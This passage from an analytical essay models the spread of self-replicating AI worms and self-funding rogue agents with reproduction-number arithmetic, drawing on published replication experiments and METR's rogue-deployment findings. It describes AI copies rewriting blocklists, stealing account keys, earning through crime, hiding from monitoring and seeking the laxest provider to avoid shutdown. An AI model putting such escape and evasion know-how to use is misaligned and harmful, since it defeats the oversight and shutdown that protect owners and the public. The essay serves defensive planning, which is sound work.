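or just over 1. If only 1% of hosts had a GPU, it would be 0.07, and the worm would soon run out of computing power even though each GPU machine still led to ten infections. Protecting the GPU machines first could therefore stop the worm with far fewer protected hosts, unless it could use computing from elsewhere, such as a rented account. The main Toronto experiment didn't test this limit, because the researchers supplied the shared pool of GPUs.

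Cheap household devices might remove the need for such GPUs. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), reported that a model with 9 billion parameters set up a working model server on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

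At that speed, 1,000 tokens take 43 minutes. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of model calls for each target. With 300 calls of 500 tokens each, the 15 boxes would need four and a half days per target, so capturing another 15 would take more than two months. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to double within days, which would require faster hardware or fewer calls. A worm could save time by storing a successful attack as an ordinary program and reusing it on identical devices. It would then work much like an older worm, and patching the flaw that the stored attack exploits would protect those devices from it.

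Anthropic also tested whether agents could spread between eight emulated Android devices. Entry was trivial because the researchers had left open a connection that required no password. An agent based on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, so no small model copied itself through the network. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that the researchers consider the results an upper bound and acknowledge, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

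Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance on this test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected to start worrying in the summer of 2027. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He is right that the tests don't demonstrate an immediate threat. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would only have shown that it could cross a network left open to attack. Whether it could then sustain an epidemic depends on how many devices each infected device goes on to infect. Anthropic attached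 this condition to its warning, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, also doubts that every infected device would hold a complete copy. He told Engadget that a real AI botnet might instead install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. The Toronto worm worked somewhat like this on machines without a GPU. Defenders could then have far fewer important machines to find than there are infected devices.

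### Many ways in

Guan and colleagues argue that patching was enough to interrupt earlier worms because each carried a fixed set of attacks, but that patching one flaw doesn't protect against everything an AI worm could try. They overstate how well patching worked against earlier worms, since partial patching stopped neither Code Red nor WannaCry. But they are right that a worm with many attacks differs from a worm with one, and we can calculate how much that difference matters.

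Let q be the share of hosts that have closed a given weakness, and let the worm be able to use n different weaknesses. A host is immune only if it has closed all of them. If owners close each weakness independently of the others, the immune fraction is qⁿ and

R = R0(1 − qⁿ).

The next table uses an R0 of 10. The second and third columns assume that 95% of hosts have closed each weakness.

| Ways in | Hosts open to the worm | R | Share that must close each weakness for R to fall below 1 |
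|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| 3 | 14% | 1.4 | 96.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3 | 97.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 6.4 | 99.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 9.2 | 99.8% |

A level of patching that easily stops a worm with one way in fails against a worm with three. If a worm has 20 ways in, nearly two thirds of hosts are open to it even when owners have closed 95% of all the holes. Patching could still stop such a worm. The herd immunity threshold remains 90% of hosts, but a host counts as immune only if it has no hole the worm can use. R falls below 1 when the average host has fewer than about 0.1 open holes.

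The calculation assumes that every host could have all 20 weaknesses. In practice, a Linux server doesn't have Windows flaws, and a camera doesn't run a company's database. If each host used only four of the 20 affected programs, 19% of hosts would be vulnerable and R would be 1.9. Removing unneeded software therefore helps in the same way as patching it.

The Toronto worm also got in through weak passwords, exposed services and other setup mistakes. Once it had identified a weakness, it succeeded about as often against these mistakes (55%) as against known software flaws (52%). A software company can send every customer a fix for a flaw, but it usually can't correct a badly chosen password. Owners who only install updates may therefore have many more open holes than their patching records show.

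### When the same machines miss every patch

Unpatched weaknesses tend to occur together on the same machines. A company that installs updates automatically will close most of them, while a forgotten server may still have them all. This overlap helps defenders, because a worm with many ways in then keeps finding the same open machines.

In each row of the next table, the worm can exploit 20 weaknesses, each of which is closed on 95% of hosts, and R0 is 10.

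| Pattern of patching | Hosts open to the worm | R |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of hosts have closed everything and 5% nothing | 5% | 0.5 |
| 90% of hosts close each weakness with a 99% chance, the rest with a 59% chance | 26% | 2.6 |
| All hosts close each weakness with a 95% chance | 64% | 6.4 |
| Every host has missed exactly one patch | 100% | 10 |

With the same average, therefore, a worm can do anything from dying out quickly to spreading as fast as it would without patching. Security teams often track the percentage of machines that have a particular patch. Against an AI worm, it would be more useful to track the percentage with no exploitable weakness, which they could estimate by testing a random sample of machines.

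The second row is probably closer to reality than the first or last, although none of the three experiments measured the correlation. Even carefully managed machines sometimes lack a patch. If each of 20 patches has a 1% chance of being missed, 18% of these machines have at least one hole.

Correlation also weakens protection when neglected machines are close together. A worm that mostly attacks nearby machines could keep spreading in one poorly run network even if the national average R is 0.5, much as measles spread in under-vaccinated communities.

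### Cleaning before the next copy

Copying an AI model takes time, and an infected machine that loses the worm before it finishes a copy infects nobody. Let s be the chance that a machine is still infected when its next copy is complete. It makes a first copy with probability s, a second with probability s², and so on. If every target is open and every attack succeeds,

R = s + s² + s³ + … = s/(1 − s).

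R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, depends on s, the share of infected machines that defenders have not cleaned in the time it takes to make one copy. R is 9 when s is 90%, 1.5 when s is 60%, and 0.67 when s is 40%. Defenders can therefore stop the worm without any patching if they clean more than half of the infected machines in that time, because R is then below 1. Immunity lowers R further. When s is 80%, R is 4, but it falls to 0.8 if 80% of hosts are also immune.

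The faster a worm copies itself, the harder this is. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days in companies. If an infected machine faces the same chance of detection every day, a worm that copies itself every two days has an s of 87% and an R of 6.7. A worm that copies itself every 54 minutes, as in the Palisade demonstration, could make about 380 copies before it is detected if it had enough targets. To bring its R below 1 by cleaning alone, defenders would have to clean more than half of the infected machines within 54 minutes.

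The Toronto worm was slower, taking about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to reason through each attack. Guan and colleagues think this gives defenders more time than a conventional worm would, but they expect the advantage to shrink as models and hardware improve. The shared GPUs may have made the worm faster than it would be in practice.

An AI worm leaves conspicuous traces. Copying Qwen3.5-122B means moving about 119 GB, which takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and 13 hours at 20 megabits per second. The worm also has to scan for targets and keep a GPU busy. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say such transfers would probably look suspicious in a monitored network. Air and colleagues agree detection is possible, but point out that companies working with AI routinely move large models.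 In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the infected machine, and that would look much like ordinary use.

The Toronto worm was easy to detect partly because the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. But its copies sometimes rewrote their own code to get past obstacles. One rewrote a built-in list of blocked addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*. A worm built by criminals could use the same ability to conceal itself, so defenders can't count on software running inside an infected machine to report the infection. Such a worm would have more difficulty disabling tools that monitor the traffic between machines.

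While R stays below 1, defenders don't have to find every copy of a self-copying agent. They only have to remove copies faster, on average, than the copies multiply. Air and colleagues argue that such an agent "cannot be contained at a single point" and that every copy must be disabled. Their colleague Jeffrey Ladish told The Guardian, as quoted by Futurism, that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. This weakest-link reasoning is right that there is no central switch, but it implies that one surviving copy defeats the defenders. A survivor does become dangerous again if R later rises above 1, as when a few machines with wrong clocks restarted Code Red.

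As with Code Red, the worm can reinfect a cleaned machine unless the owner also fixes the vulnerability that let it in. A copy that has a record of how it got in would not have to work out the attack again.

### New flaws and faster patching

The threshold formula assumes that the replicator doesn't gain new ways to infect hosts, but an AI worm can gain them by reading about newly published flaws. Three of the Toronto hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the worm's model had finished training. Given public information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%.

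How much this raises R depends on how quickly owners patch their machines. Suppose that a new flaw affecting every host is discovered every ten days on average, and that R0 is 10. If each patch takes 30 days on average to reach a host, the host has three unpatched flaws on average. About 95% of hosts have at least one, and R averages 9.5. If patches take three days, 26% of hosts are vulnerable and R averages 2.6. If they take one day, R averages 0.95.

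Those are averages over time. Right after a flaw is disclosed, nearly every host is vulnerable and R is close to 10. A worm that copies itself every hour could spread widely before the patches arrive, while one that needs several days per copy would miss most of that period. Rapid patching is therefore more effective against AI worms because they are slow. Attackers can also be quick, and someone was exploiting the Marimo flaw within ten hours of its disclosure.

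AI could speed up patching too. Guan and colleagues recommend that organizations use AI agents to attack their own networks and fix the weaknesses they find, and suggest adapting the worm to do this. Such an agent has a large advantage over the worm because the owner can give it passwords, a list of machines and permission to install updates. But unlike an attacker, the owner has to check that a patch doesn't break anything. Neither the Toronto group nor Anthropic tested which side would be faster. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the worm study, calls it a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures.

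Bailey thinks the right response is much like existing security practice: patching, isolating machines from one another and using good passwords. "Even misbehaving agents are going to have a hard time" against hardened devices, he told Engadget. He expects AI to change who does the work of building botnets more than what botnets can do. The calculations partly support him, since the measures are the same, but owners have to apply them far more completely if a worm has 20 ways in. Canal says safeguards built into open-weight models are not yet a reliable alternative, since people can remove them.

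Household devices are the hardest case because many owners never update them and some manufacturers provide no updates. Anthropic suggests that internet providers tell customers about infections and restrict infected homes to a short list of safe websites. The restriction would be a form of removal that doesn't depend on the owner fixing the device. Anthropic also points to a British law that bans easily guessed default passwords, which protects new devices before anyone buys them.

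Neither measure would reach every device quickly. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that a conventional botnet called Kimwolf had taken over more than 1.8 million Android devices by 2025. A slow AI worm could persist among such devices even if R were far below 1 in well-run company networks. Zhou and Freeman therefore recommend making machines harder to infect and preparing for replicators that never disappear completely.

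## AI agents that run on rented or stolen computing accounts

A worm has to break into each new machine it copies itself to. An AI agent could rent servers instead. Cloud companies rent out servers by the hour and AI companies sell access to their models, so a customer needs only an account and a way to pay. An agent with enough money could start a copy of itself on a rented server, and that copy could earn the money for the next one. An agent could also use stolen account keys (passwords that let a program use someone's account), and the account's owner would be charged.

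Patching does little against an agent that pays for its computing, because the agent uses the service as intended. Defenders depend on providers to refuse these agents or close their accounts. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on hijacked household devices would have no central point to shut off. A rented account always has a provider that can close it, but an agent can look for the provider least likely to do so.

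### Copying a few text files

OpenClaw agents differ from one another in a few text files, about 50 KB in total, that hold each agent's personality, instructions and memory. Anyone can download the rest of the software, and the agent uses a model that a company runs over the internet. To copy itself, the agent rents a server, installs OpenClaw, uploads its files and starts the program. Copying Qwen3.5-122B, as in the Palisade experiment, means moving more than two million times as much data.

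Some writers on AI safety call such an agent a personality self-replicator. They argued in early 2026 that it could appear sooner than an AI that steals its own weights, because copying text files takes far less skill. Its files are also easy to change. If a change helps a copy earn money or escape notice, that copy will leave more descendants, so the population could become harder to remove without anyone planning it. But most random changes to a working program don't improve it, and a lineage can die out before a useful one occurs.

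A personality self-replicator's main weakness is that it depends on a model to function. When the argument appeared, only a few companies had models that could work reliably on long tasks, and any of those companies could refuse an agent's requests. The agent could switch to another company or run an open-weight model on a rented GPU. Running an open-weight model would make the agent harder to stop but more expensive to operate, and Air and colleagues note that the most capable models may need specialized infrastructure and much more hardware.

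### A reproduction number based on income

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how an ordinary agent could become independent in four stages. At first, a person pays for everything and can stop the agent by cutting it off. Next, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs but still depends on one hosting account. It then learns to start copies elsewhere, so closing one account no longer stops all the copies. Finally, it changes its own methods when platforms change their rules or it loses a source of income.

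They give a condition for each of the middle two stages. To support itself, an agent needs enough revenue to pay for model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. For the lineage to persist, new copies must start faster than defenders take old ones down. This second condition is the familiar threshold. If each copy saves all its net income to start further copies, then

R = (net income per day × days before shutdown) ÷ cost of starting a copy.

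In a hypothetical example, each copy of an agent earns $30 a day and spends $20 on computing, leaving $10 to put toward new copies. Starting a new copy costs $100, and providers shut a copy down after 30 days on average. Each copy therefore starts an average of three others before it is shut down (R = 10 × 30 ÷ 100 = 3), and the population doubles about every ten days. If providers shut copies down after an average of eight days instead, R is 0.8 and the population dies out.

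The formula assumes that shutting down a copy doesn't destroy its savings. Qu and colleagues distinguish agents that share one wallet from agents that each have their own. With separate wallets, if a provider shuts down a copy that has saved $90, that money may be lost. The last column of the table allows for this loss, assuming that a copy faces the same risk of shutdown every day.

| Average days before shutdown | R with a shared wallet | R if each copy's savings are lost |
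|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

A shared wallet makes the agents spread faster, but defenders who gain control of it can stop every copy from paying its bills. Seizing it may be difficult, though, because anyone with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it, and no bank can freeze it.

R is very sensitive to revenue, because net income is the difference between two larger amounts, revenue and costs. If revenue fell by less than a quarter, from $30 to $23 a day, R would drop from 3 to 0.9 even if providers acted no faster. An agent that only breaks even can run until someone shuts it down, but it can't pay for a copy of itself, so its R is zero.

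Income also limits how large the population can become, much as the supply of susceptible people limits an epidemic. If all the work these agents can find is worth $3,000 a day, 130 copies will earn about $23 each, and R will fall to about 1.

### When someone else pays

An agent on a stolen account needs no income. Its spread depends on how many other usable accounts it can find before the owner notices, so it makes sense to calculate R for accounts instead of copies.

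Suppose a stolen account can run 50 copies of an agent, which together steal a new account every five days on average, and each account's owner cancels the keys after four days. R is then 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the outbreak is subcritical. One theft still leads to an average of five stolen accounts, counting the first, and 250 copies in total.

A spending limit reduces both the number of copies a stolen account can run and how far the agent spreads from it. If the owner had capped spending so that the account could run only five copies, and each copy found new keys at the same rate as before, R would fall to 0.08. One theft would then lead to between five and six copies on average.

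Agents inside an AI company may not need to steal an account, since they already run on the company's machines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. A rogue deployment does not pay for its computing, so its growth depends almost entirely on how long it can stay hidden and how much spare computing the company has.

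### How close agents are

There is little public evidence that AI agents can earn enough to pay for their own computing. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that reportedly published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. An agent with that income and that cost, running continuously, would have $32 a week left. But the two figures come from different systems, and the income figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the person who built the agent. In a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5% to a professional standard.

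Agents have become much better at some kinds of paid work since then. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), they can complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress is easy to check, but they are significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary's actions. If this pattern holds, agents' net income will rise before they get much better at avoiding shutdown, and R will depend more on how hard providers look for them.

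*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) systematically tests the abilities an AI model needs to copy itself. It divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy on new computers and keeping that copy running, and it covers these with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The five models tested could rent servers from cloud companies and write programs that spread by themselves. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require and to set up copies that would keep running.

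In 15 of the 20 groups, the best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts meets it. It may be the right standard for an agent that can retry cheaply, but each failure costs money and gives a provider another chance to notice the agent.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where Black and colleagues developed the tests, tracked models' results on 11 of the 20 test groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running.

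An agent is less likely to make a working copy than its success rates on separate tasks suggest. If it had to complete four stages in a row and each worked 60% of the time, 13% of its attempts would succeed. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the $100 copy in the earlier example would cost about $770, and R would be 0.4 instead of 3. AISI judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. Models have improved since, and the 2026 worm experiments showed that some can complete the whole sequence against undefended machines.

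An agent also has to try to copy itself. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score on replication tests wouldn't show that a model would try without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents on realistic tasks and also found that the success rate at replication was a poor guide to the risk. A person could remove this obstacle by instructing an agent to earn money and start a copy whenever it can afford one. Qu and colleagues suggest that some developers would do this for a share of the profits and others as an experiment.

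### Costs and competition

In *AI Replication* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf called autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. He argued that language models need particular GPUs for training, and that large models also need them for running. An agent would have to break into well-defended systems or learn to earn and spend money by itself, and he knew of no model that could do either.

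Part of this argument is now out of date, since the 2026 experiments showed that models can break into at least poorly defended machines. Rohlf also conceded more about money than his conclusion suggests. He thought that freelance work, surveys, advertising and rewards for reporting software flaws would probably bring in more than enough to pay for the computing an agent needs to replicate, but not enough to train new models. This limits how capable the agents can become by their own efforts, but R can exceed 1 without any training. The agents could also switch to a better open-weight model when someone else releases one.

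Competition is a more serious obstacle. If a rogue agent does a job with a model that anyone can rent, the customer can rent the same model and keep the money that would have been the agent's profit. Legitimate companies can also buy computing in bulk and don't have to hide. Prices for such work should therefore fall toward the cost of the computing, which would leave the agent with almost no profit and an R near zero.

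Qu and colleagues accept that no fully independent agents exist yet partly because it is hard for them to make a profit. But they argue that an agent doesn't need to be profitable at everything or all the time, and that falling computing costs will open up more niches. Cheaper computing helps the agent's competitors just as much, so this argument holds only for niches that legitimate businesses neglect.

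Crime is the most obvious source of income for these agents. Rohlf gives an average ransomware payment of about $5 million in 2024, which would pay for 50,000 copies at $100 each. Law-abiding companies don't compete for that money, although human criminals with the same models do. Crime also attracts the police and security researchers, so an agent that turned to it would probably earn more but be shut down sooner. In the example, an agent with ten times the net income would need to survive only one day on average, instead of ten, to keep R at 1.

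### Nine providers out of ten

Coverage is harder to interpret for rogue agents than for vaccines, because an agent can choose where to open an account, while a virus can't choose whom it meets. Suppose there are ten providers of equal size, and nine of them screen out every rogue agent. If new copies went to providers at random and didn't try again after a rejection, R would fall from 3 to 0.3, well below the threshold of 1.

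A rejected agent can apply elsewhere, though. If it tries the ten providers in random order, it will fail 4.5 times on average before it reaches the one that accepts it. At an invented $2 per failed application, this raises the cost of a copy from $100 to $109 and lowers R only from 3 to 2.75. Later copies can go straight to that provider, so R returns to 3. Weakest-link reasoning then fits better than the threshold formula, because nine careful providers barely reduce R while the tenth has room.

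The tenth provider's capacity is therefore crucial. If it can run only 500 copies, the population will reach that limit in about three months, after which a new copy can start only when an old one shuts down. If it can run a million, growth can continue for about seven months. The agents persist in either case, but 500 copies may be a nuisance, while a million would be a disaster. The best measure of coverage is the amount of computing still open to the agents. For example, screening 99% of a market that could run 100 million copies leaves room for a million.

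The shutdown time at the slowest provider with substantial capacity matters more than the average across providers. If nine providers find rogue agents within a day and the tenth takes a month, the average is about four days, which would give an R of 0.4 for agents that copy themselves once every ten days. But agents that learn where they survive longest will gather at the tenth provider, where R is 3.

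Screening doesn't have to be perfect if every provider does it. Agents struggled with identity checks in RepliBench, but an agent could hire a person to pass a check for it, and websites where agents can hire people already exist. If that cost $200 each time, a copy would cost $300 and R would fall to 1. A slightly stricter check or slightly faster shutdown would then bring R below 1. If one large provider dropped the check, R would still be 3 at that provider.

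A personality self-replicator needs a server, a model and a way to pay, and losing any of them stops it. Defenders therefore need complete coverage of only one of the three, much as the safety of Varian's city with several walls depends only on the highest wall. But within each category, the agent can look for the most careless provider.

Complete coverage of servers is hard to achieve because so many companies rent them out. Payments are also hard to control, because some services accept cryptocurrency for access to models or computing, as Qu and colleagues document. Capable models look more promising, because a few companies control the best ones and see every request. A company that identified one agent could search for others that use much of the same text and block them all at once.

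Open-weight models weaken a defence that relies on a few companies cooperating. Anyone with suitable GPUs can offer these models to customers, so the number of possible providers grows with each capable model that becomes public. An agent using an open-weight model would probably earn less than one using the best closed model, and it might have to pay for its own GPU. This could still push R below 1, but that would depend on the agent's income instead of the companies' cooperation.

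Qu and colleagues conclude that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence", since agents can spread across providers and countries. They are right if even one sizeable refuge remains where R is above 1. But if control brings R below 1 everywhere, each lineage dies out. Several of the measures they recommend would lower R, including extra costs for fully automated customers and monitoring for unusual patterns in how programs rent servers.

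Large shutdowns don't necessarily stop the spread permanently. In 2021, authorities from eight countries took down the servers of Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers, and within a year it was spreading again. Emotet's human operators could rebuild it. Self-funding agents could rebuild without human help if a few copies survived with enough money to start again and a provider was willing to accept their payment.
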